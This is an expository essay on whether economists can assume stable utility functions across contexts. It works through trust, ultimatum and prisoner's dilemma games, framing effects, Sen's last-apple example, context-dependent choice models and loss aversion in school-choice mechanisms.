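# Stable utility functions across contexts, and how to model reciprocity and other norms in estimated preferences

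## The question, and the games used to study it

A utility function assigns each option a number such that a person chooses the option with the highest number. Economists use utility functions to summarise what people prefer and to predict what they will choose. They usually assume that a person's function stays the same when prices, incomes and surroundings change. Experiments have cast doubt on this assumption, because people choose differently when an experimenter describes the same payoffs in different words, adds another option to the menu, or lets someone watch.

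In a hypothetical experiment, a woman and a stranger each start with 50 cents. The stranger sends her his 50 cents, which the experimenter triples, so she now has $2.00. She can keep it all and leave him with nothing, or return a dollar so that each has $1.00. She returns the dollar when the stranger will learn what she did, but keeps it when nobody can find out.

The woman is invented, but the payoffs come from an experiment by Castillo, in *Moral hazard and reciprocity*, and her behaviour has some support in the data. Castillo compared this game with a version in which chance forces the recipient to keep the money one time in five, so that the sender cannot tell selfishness from bad luck. Recipients in that version returned money no more often than the others, and if anything less often. Regner (2016), in *Reciprocity under moral wiggle room*, found a larger effect. One recipient in 16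 chose selfishly when the choice was plain to see (three in 16 when participants swapped roles and played again), against 37.5 to 45 per cent in three versions that offered an excuse or a way to hide the choice. But van der Weele, Kulisa and colleagues (2010), in *Resisting Moral Wiggle Room*, gave recipients a similar excuse in an experiment with 256 people and found no difference. Both Regner and van der Weele and colleagues put different people in each version, so they could observe a shift in the share of selfish choices but not whether any one person would switch.

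Suppose, though, that the woman does switch. She may have two sets of preferences, a generous one for company and a selfish one for when she is alone. Or she may have a single utility function that counts both money and being seen to return a favour. If being seen is worth $1.50 to her, then in company returning the dollar is worth 1.00 + 1.50 = 2.50, against 2.00 for keeping everything. Alone, returning it is worth only 1.00 against 2.00, so the same function explains both choices. Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, use a general version of this approach, in which utility depends on social norms and scrutiny as well as wealth. However, any value above $1.00 would fit her two choices, so they put a lower limit on what being seen is worth but do little to test whether this explanation is true.

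### Terms

A utility function doesn't have to be selfish. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025) mentions apples, the weather and a split of money between oneself and someone else as things that can go into one. If someone always picks tea over coffee, their function could give tea 2 and coffee 1, or tea 200 and coffee 1, since only the order matters for a choice like this. The definition does rule out cycles, because no set of numbers fits a person who picks tea over coffee, coffee over juice, and juice over tea.

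Economists mostly infer the numbers from people's choices, an approach called *revealed preference*. A shopper who takes an apple over an equally priced pear reveals a preference for the apple. This shows how the shopper ranks the two fruits, but not why. Stanley and colleagues point out that people may choose the same split of money out of generosity, guilt, a wish to come out ahead, or indifference.

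*Material payoffs* are what the experimenter gives participants, normally money. *Utilities* are numbers that represent how a person ranks outcomes, taking into account everything they care about. In the opening case, returning the dollar has the same material payoffs in both situations but different utilities. Game theorists state their theories in utilities, while experimenters pay in dollars, and mixing up the two causes a lot of confusion. Camerer (1997), in *Progress in Behavioral Game Theory*, notes that theorists can avoid the problem by assuming that utilities already include any concern for others. When the payoffs are in dollars, predictions depend on how a player's utility combines her own money with other people's.

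*Context* means everything about a choice situation other than the material payoffs: the wording, the other options on offer, who is watching, what happened before. Whether the stranger will learn what the woman did is part of the context. A *frame* is narrower, one of several descriptions of the same options and payoffs. In one version of an example from Camerer, people receive $10 and choose between losing $5 for certain and a coin flip that loses them $10 or nothing. In the other, they start with nothing and choose between gaining $5 for certain and a coin flip that wins them $10 or nothing. The possible final sums are the same, yet people gamble more often when the experimenter talks of losses. This violates *invariance*, the requirement that preferences between options do not depend on how the options are described. An audience is a real feature of the world, and a person may reasonably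 care about it. If a change of wording alone changed someone's choice, it would be harder to say what they cared about, unless the wording also changed which action they thought was right.

A choice is *dominated* if some available alternative does at least as well in every possible case and better in at least one. Suppose two free lottery tickets both pay $5 if a coin lands heads, but on tails one pays $1 and the other pays nothing. Taking the ticket that pays nothing on tails is a dominated choice. "Better" can mean better in money or better in utility, and the distinction matters because someone who maximises utility never, by definition, makes a choice that is dominated in utility. Anyone who defends a choice that is dominated in money therefore has to argue that the person cared about something besides the money.

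A *social norm* is a group's shared view of what one ought to do in a given kind of situation. Tipping is the usual example. Levitt and List observe that out-of-town visitors tip at restaurants they never intend to revisit, even when they dine alone, and suggest that the habit is stronger on a first date or in front of business clients.

### Five games

Most of the evidence comes from a few small games, which strangers usually play anonymously and often only once. The benchmark in each is a money-maximiser, a player whose utility is her own payoff and who expects the other players to be money-maximisers too.

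In the *dictator game*, one player receives $10 and decides how much to give to a second player, who has no say. A player who maximises their own money gives nothing. Typically, more than 60 per cent of people give something, and the average gift is around a fifth of the money. Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022) report in *From outcome-based to language-based preferences* that the choices bunch at zero and at an equal split. The game is too simple to separate altruism from a dislike of inequality, because each dollar given, up to half the money, makes the other player richer and also narrows the gap between the two.

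In the *ultimatum game*, the proposer offers a split of the $10, and the second player, the responder, can reject it, in which case both get nothing. A money-maximising responder accepts any positive amount, so a money-maximising proposer offers the smallest amount possible. In experiments, most offers fall between a quarter and a half of the money, and responders reject offers below a fifth about half the time. A responder who turns down $2 gives up that money to take $8 away from the proposer. Camerer cites evidence that people are more willing to accept a lopsided split when a chance device produced it than when the person who gains from it chose it, which suggests that they object partly to the act of offering it.

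In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect. In the simultaneous version, neither knows the other's choice. With Camerer's payoffs, read as dollars, they get $3 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Defecting pays better whatever the other player does (5 against 3, or 1 against 0), so two money-maximisers both defect and get $1 each instead of $3. Many people cooperate anyway. In *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024), 57 per cent cooperated when another person was choosing on the other side.

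*Reciprocity* seems to explain this behavior much better than plain altruism does. Reciprocity means rewarding kind treatment and punishing unkind treatment, even at a cost to oneself. To see the problem with altruism, suppose a player values each dollar the other gets at a fraction *a* of a dollar of her own. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3 + 3*a* and defecting is worth 5, so she cooperates only if *a* is above 2/3. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5*a* and defecting is worth 1 + *a*, so she cooperates if *a* is above 1/4. A player with *a* equal to 1/2 would therefore cooperate with defectors and defect against cooperators. Real players, by contrast, are more likely to cooperate when they expect the other player to cooperate.

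In the sequential version, the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. A money-maximiser who moves second always defects, and one who moves first expects this and defects too. In practice, many second movers cooperate if the first mover did. This version makes it easier to infer preferences from choices, because the second mover already knows what the other player did. In the simultaneous game, someone who defects may be selfish, or may be willing to cooperate but expect the other player to defect.

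Levitt and List describe the *trust game* as a sequential prisoner's dilemma in which the players choose amounts. The first mover has $10 and can send any part of it to the second mover. The experimenter triples whatever she sends, and the second mover returns as much as he likes. If she sends everything and he returns half of the $30, they have $15 each. A money-maximiser would return nothing as second mover and send nothing as first mover. First movers typically send about half of their money. Second movers return more when they receive more, often just enough for the sender to break even.

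The opening case and Regner's experiment are both trust games reduced to two choices for each player. In Regner's experiment, described here in slightly simplified form, the first player could take a safe €2 each or let the recipient choose between €5 each and €6 for himself with €1 for the first player.

Regner also offered the same pair of options to dictators, whom nobody had trusted. A third of the dictators took the selfish option, compared with one in 16 trusted recipients. *Outcome-based preferences*, which depend only on the payoffs each person ends up with, cannot explain this gap, because the final payoffs were the same. The groups were small, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

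The *public-goods game* extends the dilemma to a group. Four players have $10 each, and every dollar put into a common pool pays 50 cents to each of the four. If all of them contribute everything, each ends up with $20; if nobody contributes, each keeps $10. But a contributor gets back only 50 cents of each dollar she puts in, so a money-maximiser contributes nothing, and a lone free-rider among three full contributors ends up with $25. People typically contribute about half of their money when they play once. When they play repeatedly, contributions fall towards zero over the later rounds. This decline alone doesn't show that preferences changed, because a player who is always willing to match what others give would also cut back after meeting a few free-riders.

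Behaviour varies widely between people. Jackson, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI*, studied the choices of 78,657 people from more than 35 countries in ten roles from games of this sort. Most played in classrooms, often without pay. Some people chose what would earn them the most money, some chose what made the total payoff largest, and others did neither. Fehr and Charness (2025), in *Social Preferences*, reviewed the literature and concluded that purely self-interested people are a minority.

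### Three questions

The question is whether we can defend the assumption of *stable preferences*, which means that one utility function with fixed parameters describes preferences in every context under study. *Measuring Social Norms and Preferences Using Experimental Games* (2004) reports that the same people spend money to lower others' payoffs in some situations and to raise them in others. A reciprocator with unchanging preferences would do exactly this, even though the behaviour looks unstable. But a defence of stability could become unfalsifiable, because a function that can assign a new number to every situation will fit any record of choices without predicting the next one. The assumption becomes testable when parameters estimated in one context have to predict choices in another.

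Dominated choices raise a different problem. The responder who rejects $2 has made a choice that is dominated in money. An *unusual utility function*, which depends on more than her own payoff and can include spite or disappointment, could explain her choice, but so could a misunderstanding of the rules. When is the unusual function a fair explanation, and when are we using it only to avoid calling any choice a mistake?

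Another question is how to represent norm-following in a utility function that will be estimated. The woman in the opening case might return the dollar because she likes repaying kindness, because she thinks one ought to, or because she wants others to think well of her. A *norm term* represents the second motive by rewarding following the norm or penalising breaking it, whether or not anyone sees. An *image term* represents the third by rewarding being seen, by others or by oneself, as someone who follows the norm. A motive left out of the function still affects the data. Stanley and colleagues warn that without a separate term for altruism, concern for others appears as aversion to inequality, and a missing norm term could distort the estimates in the same way.

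Anyone who infers values from behaviour faces this problem. An observer who saw the woman only in company would conclude that she was generous, and one who saw her only in secret would conclude that she was selfish. Each would predict her behaviour wrongly in the other setting, and more observations of the same kind would only make them more confident in their conclusions.

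## Arguments for and against assuming that preferences are stable

An observer who saw the woman both in company and alone could say that her tastes changed when the stranger stopped watching. Many economists would reject that explanation, more for methodological reasons than psychological ones. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, argued that an economist who attributes a change in behaviour to a change in taste has given up on explaining it. They wrote that unstable tastes provide "endless degrees of freedom". If someone buys more music this year and less next year, an economist could say that she came to like music more and then came to like it less. That explanation would fit any purchases, so nobody could have used it to predict these.

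In "De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum" (1977), Stigler and Becker proposed explaining changes in behavior by looking for changes in prices or incomes while holding tastes fixed. They counted the time a person spends getting what she wants as part of its price. They also claimed, more boldly, that tastes hardly differ between people.

Their best example comes from Alfred Marshall, who remarked that people who hear more good music tend to want more of it. In Stigler and Becker's model, a listener's utility depends on how much she appreciates music. She produces appreciation from time and skill, and listening builds her skill. If an hour gives a novice one unit of appreciation and a practised listener two, practice halves the time needed to produce a unit. The listener's utility function hasn't changed, but she consumes more appreciation for the same reason that a shopper buys more apples when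 the price halves.

With heroin, by contrast, euphoria costs more the more someone uses, because each dose reduces the euphoria that later doses produce. If a unit of euphoria takes one dose at first and two doses later, a user who cuts back from ten units to eight still goes from ten doses to sixteen. Use rises in this way only if demand for euphoria responds weakly to its cost. Stigler and Becker therefore predicted that a tax should have a relatively small effect on addicts' use of a harmfully addictive good and a relatively large effect on their use of a beneficially addictive one. The assumption that tastes can change does not by itself predict the effect of either tax.

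But nobody can directly observe a listener's stock of musical skill. *Accounting for Changing Tastes* (Jacobs, 2016) collects the objections. Cowen complained that "listening makes music more relaxing" is hardly a different theory from "listening makes people like music more". Sobel pointed out that the modeller can choose how much skill people have, how skill turns into enjoyment, and what they enjoy. With that much freedom, a stable function can fit any history of purchases too.

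Jacobs concludes that stability is, strictly speaking, a matter of definition. When behaviour changes, a modeller can say that preferences changed, or can look for something else that changed at the same time and add it to the utility function. For example, if someone buys boots in January and ice cream in July, at the same prices and on the same income, we can include the season in the function and call her preferences stable. A modeller who finds no suitable variable can still assume that something unobserved changed. Stigler and Becker partly conceded this. They called their own hypothesis "trivial", in the sense that it only tells economists to apply standard economic logic as widely as they can, and said that economists would have to judge it by its usefulness.

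The methodological argument is therefore a better reason to restrict what modellers put in the utility function than to assume that preferences are stable. The season is a good explanation because we can check the date before the shopper buys anything. A hidden stock of skill is a worse one unless evidence other than the purchases establishes its size. Once a modeller has fixed what goes into the function, people's choices can contradict it. *Supplemental Appendix for Social Preferences* (Fehr and Charness, 2025) describes a test of this kind by Andreoni and Miller, in which 176 students each made eight to eleven choices in dictator games. The price of giving varied, so that a dollar given up could bring the recipient as much as $4. Fewer than 2 per cent of the students made choices that no well-behaved utility function could fit. So few choices leave little room for contradiction, and the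 experiment didn't vary the context, but the students could still have failed the test.

### Stability as a standard of rationality

Another defence is that people ought to have stable preferences, whether or not they do. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Tversky and Kahneman ranked the assumptions behind expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk, by how hard they would be to give up. They put invariance and dominance at the top. Under their version of invariance, two descriptions count as the same problem if the chooser would see them that way on reflection.

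They then showed how easily people break both rules. They asked 150 people to imagine facing two decisions at the same time:

- Decision 1: take A, a sure gain of $240 (84 per cent chose this), or B, a 25 per cent chance of gaining $1,000 and a 75 per cent chance of gaining nothing (16 per cent).
- Decision 2: take C, a sure loss of $750 (13 per cent), or D, a 75 per cent chance of losing $1,000 and a 25 per cent chance of losing nothing (87 per cent).

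Most people took the sure gain but gambled to avoid the sure loss. Together, these choices, A and D, give a 25 per cent chance of winning $240 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $760, because the sure $240 offsets part of the $1,000 loss. B with C gives a 25 per cent chance of winning $250 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $750, so people who choose it are $10 better off whether they win or lose. Yet 73 per cent of people chose A with D, and only 3 per cent chose B with C. When Tversky and Kahneman showed people the combined gambles, everybody chose the better one. They report the same pattern in a smaller version with real money.

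If people had made each decision without considering the other, we would expect 84 per cent of 87 per cent, or 73 per cent, to choose both A and D, which is the share that did. This fits Tversky and Kahneman's explanation that people evaluated the decisions separately and never added the options together.

No utility function that depends only on final sums of money, and rises with them, can account for choosing A with D. A function defined over the gain or loss in each separate decision can, and Tversky and Kahneman offer one. In their *prospect theory*, people first frame a problem and then value each gain or loss from a neutral starting point, with each further dollar gained or lost mattering less. The value function can stay fixed even as the framing changes from two small problems to one large one. Whether such a function explains the choice or merely excuses it is disputed, as it is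 for unusual utility functions in general.

Tversky and Kahneman concluded that no theory of choice can be both an acceptable standard and an accurate description. They added that people are very surprised to learn what they have picked. That surprise suggests that they accept the standard they broke and would want an adviser to do the addition for them. This is a decent argument for stability as an ideal, but the same data are evidence against it as a description of what people do unaided.

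The *money pump* argument is meant to show that inconsistent preferences cost money. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea, and he starts with a cup of tea. He pays 10 cents to swap the tea for juice, 10 cents to swap the juice for coffee, and 10 cents to swap the coffee for tea. He has tea again but is 30 cents poorer, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

In Jacobs's account of the literature, Cubitt and Sugden showed that cyclical preferences don't by themselves make a person exploitable. Anand and Schick pointed out that someone with such preferences can remember the earlier swaps, see where they are leading and decline the next one. Sugden also argued that competition among traders would protect such a person, since no single trader could stop them from dealing with others. However, Chu and Chu found in an experiment that people with cyclical preferences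 began to choose consistently after someone exploited them. Exploitation can evidently teach consistency, but this is little evidence of how people choose when nobody is exploiting them.

Preferences can also differ between contexts without forming a cycle within any of them. The woman who returns the dollar in company and keeps it when alone has no cycle in either setting. To pump her, a trader would have to keep adding and removing the audience and charge her each time. Similarly, someone whose ranking of tea and coffee depended on the wording of the menu could be exploited only by a café that kept rewriting it, and he could go to another café. Jacobs makes a similar point about preferences that depend on which options are on offer. Money pumps therefore give people a reason to avoid some inconsistencies in some markets, but they don't show that one utility function covers every context.

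### An evolutionary argument

A separate argument skips rationality and asks what natural selection would have favoured. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, start from a game in which two players each choose a level of effort. Player *i* receives

*a*ᵢ(*κa*ⱼ + *m* − *a*ᵢ),

where *a*ᵢ is her own effort, *a*ⱼ is the other player's, and *m* is a positive constant. The number *κ* measures what one player's effort does to the other. If *κ* is positive, effort helps the other player, and if *κ* is negative, it hurts. These payoffs are evolutionary fitness, so strategies that earn more spread. What a player tries to maximise, though, is her own payoff plus *α* times the other player's payoff. A positive *α* makes her altruistic and a negative *α* makes her spiteful.

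Earlier theorists had assumed that every player maximises a function of this sort and can see everyone else's *α*. Under those assumptions, evolution leads to *α* = *κ*/(2 − *κ*). With *κ* = 0.5, players put a weight of one third on each other's payoffs, and with *κ* = −0.5 the weight is −0.2. An altruistic player benefits when *κ* is positive because the other player sees the altruism, expects more effort, and responds with more effort.

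DiGiovanni and colleagues add players who ignore everybody's preferences and always make the same effort. The earlier result then fails in a single game. If working out the best response takes even slightly more thought than repeating a fixed action, the only stable strategy is to repeat the action that selfish players would have settled on, so evolution produces a habit that requires no utility function.

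When the same players face two different games, however, a creature of habit has to store two actions to do well in both. With *m* = 1, for example, the selfish equilibrium effort is 0.67 when *κ* is 0.5 and 0.4 when *κ* is −0.5. A utility-maximiser stores only *α* and works out her action in each game. If each stored number lowers a player's payoff, she can do better than the creature of habit.

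This was tested in simulations with ten players and thirty rounds. In each round, players usually switched to the best reply to a randomly drawn opponent and occasionally to a random strategy. The penalty for calculation was 0.00001. With no penalty for stored numbers, most populations ended up playing the selfish equilibrium. With a penalty of 0.0015 per stored number, the population settled on maximising a utility function with a non-zero *α* in all five mixtures of helpful and harmful games tested. At penalties in between, populations alternated between selfish utility-maximisers and players who acted out of habit. In other runs, where the two games were nearly alike or one of them was very rare, a single fixed action prevailed.

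The penalty for a stored number therefore had to be around 150 times the penalty for the ability to calculate. DiGiovanni and colleagues acknowledge that this might look unrealistic, but reply that an animal needs to acquire the ability to calculate only once, whereas it has to learn a habit for each new situation and recognise when the habit applies. That seems plausible, but they don't measure either penalty.

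The model also assumes part of what defenders of stability want it to prove. Every utility-maximiser in it uses the same *α* in every game, and none competes against a utility-maximiser whose *α* changes from game to game. The games also differ in their payoffs but not in their wording or audience. The result gives a reason why people might carry one set of concerns from game to game, but leaves open whether those concerns would stay the same if a game were described differently.

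### What counts as the same option

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued that we can't tell whether a set of choices is consistent without knowing something about the person's objectives, values or norms. In his best-known example, a dinner guest sees one apple left in the fruit basket and takes nothing, but would have taken an apple if there had been two. He prefers taking nothing to taking an apple in the first case and the reverse in the second, so no utility function over those two options fits both choices. His choices are still reasonable, because it is polite to leave the last apple.

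Adding a term for the norm lets a stable utility function explain both choices. If an apple is worth 2 to him, nothing is worth 0, and taking the last apple carries a penalty of 3, then the last apple is worth 2 − 3 = −1 and he leaves it. When there are two apples, taking one is worth 2, so he takes it. The function is stable because it treats "the last apple" and "an apple with another left over" as different options.

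Jacobs recounts two more of Sen's cases. In the first, someone who would never choose the largest slice of cake may be glad if the host puts it on his plate, so who chooses can matter as well as what is on the menu. In the second, a man accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea but declines if the acquaintance offers tea or cocaine. His taste for tea may not have changed, but he has learned something about his host from the offer of cocaine. A modeller who explained his refusal with a new preference would be mistaking a change of belief for a change of taste.

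Redescribing the options without limits is dangerous because it can explain away any inconsistency. Suppose someone picks tea over coffee on Monday and coffee over tea on Tuesday. We could call these choices consistent by treating Monday's tea and Tuesday's tea as different drinks. Tversky and Kahneman's clause about reflection helps limit such redescriptions. On reflection, the guest would insist that the last apple is different, but the people who chose A with D would be unlikely to insist that their $240 was better than $250.

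But asking people can give the wrong answer. Jacobs notes that someone who likes to think of herself as consistent may unconsciously blame circumstances for a change in her preferences. A stricter test is to use the new description to predict other choices. If the guest is leaving the apple for other people, he should eat it when he dines alone, or when the host brings another full basket. If he still refuses, the penalty for taking the last apple was the wrong explanation.

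A utility function can predict the guest's behaviour perfectly and still be a misleading measure of what is good for him. The repaired function gives the last apple a value of −1, but the guest might enjoy that apple as much as any other. According to Jacobs, Sen holds that a single ranking can't represent a person's self-interest, well-being, norms and decisions all at once.

The same difficulty arises when we compare experiments, because the analyst has to decide which features of a situation people care about. Fehr and Charness call stability "theory-dependent" and illustrate this with an ultimatum experiment by Blount, in which the offer was chosen by the proposer in one version and by a random device in the other.

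Suppose a responder faces an offer of $2 out of $10. If he is averse to inequality, accepting might be worth 2 − 6*b* to him, where *b* is how much he minds each dollar of the $6 gap. Rejecting is worth 0, so he rejects if *b* is above 1/3, regardless of where the offer came from. Now suppose he rejects the offer from a person but accepts it from the device. An analyst who assumes inequality aversion will find that *b* is above 1/3 in the first case and below 1/3 in the second, and will report unstable preferences.

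An analyst who assumes reciprocity can explain both of the responder's choices with the same preference. Suppose punishing an unkind proposer is worth $3 to the responder, and punishing an unlucky one is worth nothing. He rejects the $2 offer when a person chose it, because punishing that person is worth more to him than $2, and accepts it when a device chose it, because he gains nothing by punishing.

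Reciprocity theory uses kindness much as Stigler and Becker use musical skill, to explain different choices with stable preferences. But the experimenter controls whether a person or a device makes the offer, so the theory's predictions are fixed before anyone chooses. A responder who accepted low offers from people but rejected them from the device would contradict it. The theory also applies outside the ultimatum game and is consistent with the difference Regner found between trusted recipients and dictators.

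A single test can't establish whether preferences are stable. As Jacobs points out, a test of stability assumes that people choose rationally, and a test of rationality assumes that their preferences are stable. If the results look odd, either assumption may be false, or the analyst may have specified the wrong utility function.

### Giving up the single function

Some psychologists think it is a mistake to search for the right utility function, because people have no preexisting preferences about many choices. Lichtenstein and Slovic reported in 1971 that people's rankings of gambles can reverse depending on whether they choose between the gambles or price them. Typically, people choose a good chance of a modest prize over a small chance of a large one, but put a higher price on the second gamble. If they already had a ranking, both methods should have revealed it. On the *constructed preferences*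 view, people form a preference when a question requires one, and how they form it depends on the question.

Jacobs describes a moderate version, in which settled preferences are worth having for choices that people face often, but improvising takes less effort for rare ones. If so, someone's taste in breakfast should be steadier than their taste in gambles or in anonymous splits of an experimenter's money. That would be a concern for the field, which relies heavily on such gambles and splits.

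Plott's rival *discovered preference* hypothesis is that people have stable preferences but need practice, feedback and incentives to discover them. Mirrlees had earlier compared this to visiting the Taj Mahal. You may already have a taste in the matter, even though you don't know what the visit will be like for you until you get there. In some of the experiments Jacobs reviews, violations became rarer when the design changed, but in others they persisted even when the tasks were simple. He adds that no experiment can refute the hypothesis unless its supporters say how much practice is enough, because otherwise they can always ask for more.

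Bermúdez (2022), in *Rational framing effects*, argues against invariance itself. His example is Macbeth, who would rather do his duty to the king than murder him, but would rather take the throne bravely than do his duty. Macbeth knows that taking the throne means murdering the king, so unlike Sen's guest, he can't say that he faced two different options. Bermúdez thinks such preferences can still be rational, because each description draws attention to real reasons that the other plays down.

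The obvious objection is that Macbeth has to choose between the murder and his duty. Say that loyalty counts 5 against the murder and ambition counts 4 in favour. If he considers both, the murder is worth −1, doing his duty is worth 0, and he stays loyal. His preference reverses only if he ignores loyalty, and it's hard to see why ignoring a reason he accepts would be rational. Ignoring loyalty would also let whoever describes the choice to him, such as Lady Macbeth, control what he decides.

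A defender of Bermúdez could deny that loyalty and ambition have a common scale. Jacobs reports that critics of standard theory have long argued that people may be unable to compare two alternatives. If Macbeth cannot compare his, he has no complete ranking and therefore no ordinary utility function, stable or not.

Bermúdez has a stronger case with self-control, where he argues that people can deliberately reframe temptations and long-term goals. A dieter who thinks of a dessert as a broken promise has chosen that description herself, but presumably she chose it because she cares about her health, and that concern looks stable. Unlike the people offered the concurrent gambles, who dropped A with D as soon as they saw the sums, she can keep both descriptions in view and still feel torn. Showing people both descriptions side by side would therefore help to separate oversights from real conflicts.

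Some models take a middle position between a single utility function for all contexts and preferences constructed anew for each choice, by letting utility vary with context according to a stated rule. *Choice via Dual Ownership* (2026) gives a person two rankings and lets the menu determine which one applies. Under one version of the rule, the second ranking applies once the menu is large enough, and continues to apply as more options are added. Sen's guest fits this model easily, with a ranking based on politeness for small menus and one based more on appetite for large menus.

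Standard theory requires that a person who picks an option from a menu still picks it when other options are removed. The guest's choices violate this requirement. The paper proves that choices fit the two-ranking rule exactly when they satisfy a particular weaker form of the requirement. The rule is therefore testable, because it permits some reversals and forbids others.

Lim (2021), in *Ordered Reference Dependent Choice*, allows more than two utility functions but ties each one to an option. A person has a fixed order of reference points, and the highest-placed option on the menu determines which function she uses. Ten options can form 1,023 menus, but she can have at most ten functions. Lim also works out how much evidence would refute the model. Two observations can be enough to refute standard theory, as when someone picks coffee from a menu of tea, coffee and juice, then picks tea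 when offered only tea and coffee. Lim's model is consistent with those choices, because juice might have been the reference point on the full menu. It is refuted if the same person also picks juice over coffee. Whichever drink was the reference point on the full menu is in at least one of the two pairs, and it would be the reference point there too. She should therefore have used the same function for that pair and picked coffee again.

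When Lim applies the model to sharing, the reference point is the most equal split available. Someone might keep $8 and give $2 when the only alternative is to keep $6 and give $4, but choose that alternative once an even split is also available. In the model, adding options can make people more willing to share, but never less willing.

*Non-Allais Paradox and Context-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (Honda and Sun, 2024) applies the idea to gambles. In its model, the utility function a person uses depends on how likely a gamble is to end in a disappointing prize. For example, suppose two gambles each pay nothing 90 per cent of the time. In the remaining 10 per cent, one pays $150, and the other is equally likely to pay $100 or $200. A person who expects to be disappointed anyway may prefer the riskier gamble. If both gambles instead pay $90 in the 90 per cent branch, the model predicts that she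 may switch to the safer one, because disappointment is no longer likely. Expected utility theory rules out this switch, because the 90 per cent branch is the same in both gambles and cancels out.

How much this explains depends on how many utility functions the modeller allows. The simplest version has two, separated by a threshold probability of disappointment, and a few well-chosen gambles could refute it. The general version allows a different function for every probability of disappointment, so it is harder to refute.

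## Choices that look dominated, and the utility functions proposed to explain them

A player who cooperates in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma makes a choice that is dominated in money. Camerer points out that the prediction that she would defect assumes both that people obey dominance and that they care only about their own money. Her cooperation shows that at least one of these assumptions is false, but not which one, so we can't conclude from it alone that she made a mistake.

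Most economists would first give up the assumption that people care only about money, because many dictators give money away in the dictator game, which is easy to understand and doesn't require predicting what anyone else will do. If people also care about other things, defecting may no longer be dominant.

The table uses Camerer's payoffs again to show what each outcome is worth to a money-maximiser, to an altruist who values each dollar the other player gets at 75 cents, and to a player who cares about her own money but feels $3 worth of guilt if she defects against a cooperator.

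| Her choice | Other player's choice | Money-maximiser | Altruist | Guilt-prone player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 5.25 | 3 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 3.75 | 0 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 1.75 | 1 |

All three players obey dominance. The money-maximiser does better by defecting, whether the other player cooperates or defects. The altruist does better by cooperating in both cases, so for her defection is the dominated choice. The guilt-prone player wants to match whatever the other player does, and she cooperates if she thinks he is more likely than not to cooperate.

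The same repair works for the responder who rejects $2 out of $10 in the ultimatum game. If each dollar the proposer gets bothers her as much as losing 30 cents, accepting is worth 2 − 0.3 × 8 = −0.4, so she does better by rejecting. With the same weight, she should accept $3, which is worth 3 − 0.3 × 7 = 0.9, and pay a dollar to destroy $4 of a stranger's money. She should also reject $2 from a random device as readily as from a person, but people generally don't behave that way. Simple spite therefore fits the single rejection but is a poor general explanation.

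### Leaving a good school off the list

Economists have put one unusual utility function through much harder tests, in a setting where other people's payoffs hardly matter. Many school systems and universities assign places by a procedure called *deferred acceptance*. Each applicant submits a ranked list of schools, and her application goes to the first one. Each school provisionally holds the strongest applicants it has room for and rejects the rest, whose applications go to the next schools on their lists. If a stronger applicant applies later, the school drops a weaker one. Places become final only when no applications are left to send.

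Because places stay provisional, schools consider later applications on equal terms with earlier ones. An applicant whose first choice rejects her has the same chance at her second choice as if she had listed it first. Ranking schools in her true order therefore never gets her a worse place than any other list would, whatever the other applicants do. Economists call such a procedure *strategy-proof*. Leaving off a school she would like to attend is a dominated choice, judged only by where she ends up.

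*Strategic Behavior in a Strategy Proof Environment* describes applicants who ranked a place without funding above the same place with funding, even though the organisers had told them that nobody would publish the lists and that the funding came with no strings attached. *Expectations-Based Loss Aversion May Help Explain Seemingly Dominated Choices in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Dreyfuss, Heffetz and Rabin, 2019 working paper, published in a journal in 2022) reports field studies from Israel, Hungary and Australia. In these, between 19 and 35 per cent of the lists that included a programme with funding either ranked the unfunded place above the funded one or left the funded one off. Most of these misreports cost nothing, because the applicant would not have won the funding. In Hungary, though, 12 to 19 per cent of them were costly, with an average loss of $3,000 to $3,500.

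Dreyfuss, Heffetz and Rabin suggest that some of these applicants are choosing deliberately. Submitting a list creates expectations, and an applicant who lists a top school may start to hope for it. If disappointment would hurt enough, she may prefer not to list the school. This explanation draws on Kőszegi and Rabin's theory that people compare outcomes with their expectations, and that a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. The number *λ* measures how much more, so a person with *λ* = 1 has no loss aversion.

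Meisner and von Wangenheim (2022), in *Loss aversion in strategy-proof school-choice mechanisms*, give the simplest version. Suppose an elite school is worth *V* more to an applicant than her fallback, and she would get in with probability *p*. Listing it is then worth

*pV* − Λ*p*(1 − *p*)*V*,

where Λ is the extra weight on losses, which equals *λ* − 1 under the usual convention. Take *V* = 100, *p* = 0.1 and *λ* = 2.5, so that Λ = 1.5. The chance of a place is worth 10. If she gets in, the result beats her expectations by 90, and a 10 per cent chance of that feeling adds 9. If she doesn't get in, she falls short of her expectations by 10. That hurts as much as losing 25, and a 90 per cent chance of it takes away 22.5. The total is 10 + 9 − 22.5 = −3.5. Leaving the school off is worth 0, so she leaves it off, although she would gladly accept a place there.

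At *p* = 0.5, listing the school is worth 50 − 37.5 = 12.5, so she lists it. She leaves it off when the probability is below one third. Ordinary risk aversion can't explain leaving it off, because the longer list gives her an outcome at least as good in every case.

Dreyfuss, Heffetz and Rabin use a slightly different formula. They assume the applicant also gets some pleasure from the good news of acquiring a chance at the school when she submits her list, so they count the first term twice: 2*pV* − (*λ* − 1)*p*(1 − *p*)*V*. For the same applicant this gives 20 − 13.5 = 6.5, so she lists the school, whereas Meisner and von Wangenheim's formula predicts that she leaves it off. Both versions of the idea are reasonable, but applicants leave a school off only if *λ* is above 3 in the first and above 2 in the second.

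Milder loss aversion can still change how an applicant ranks schools. Suppose she is certain of a place at one school and has an even chance at another that she prefers. Under Dreyfuss, Heffetz and Rabin's formula with *λ* = 2, she ranks the safe school first unless the other is worth at least 1.67 times as much to her. She has become attached to the life she expects at the safe school, and a place at the one she prefers would mean losing it.

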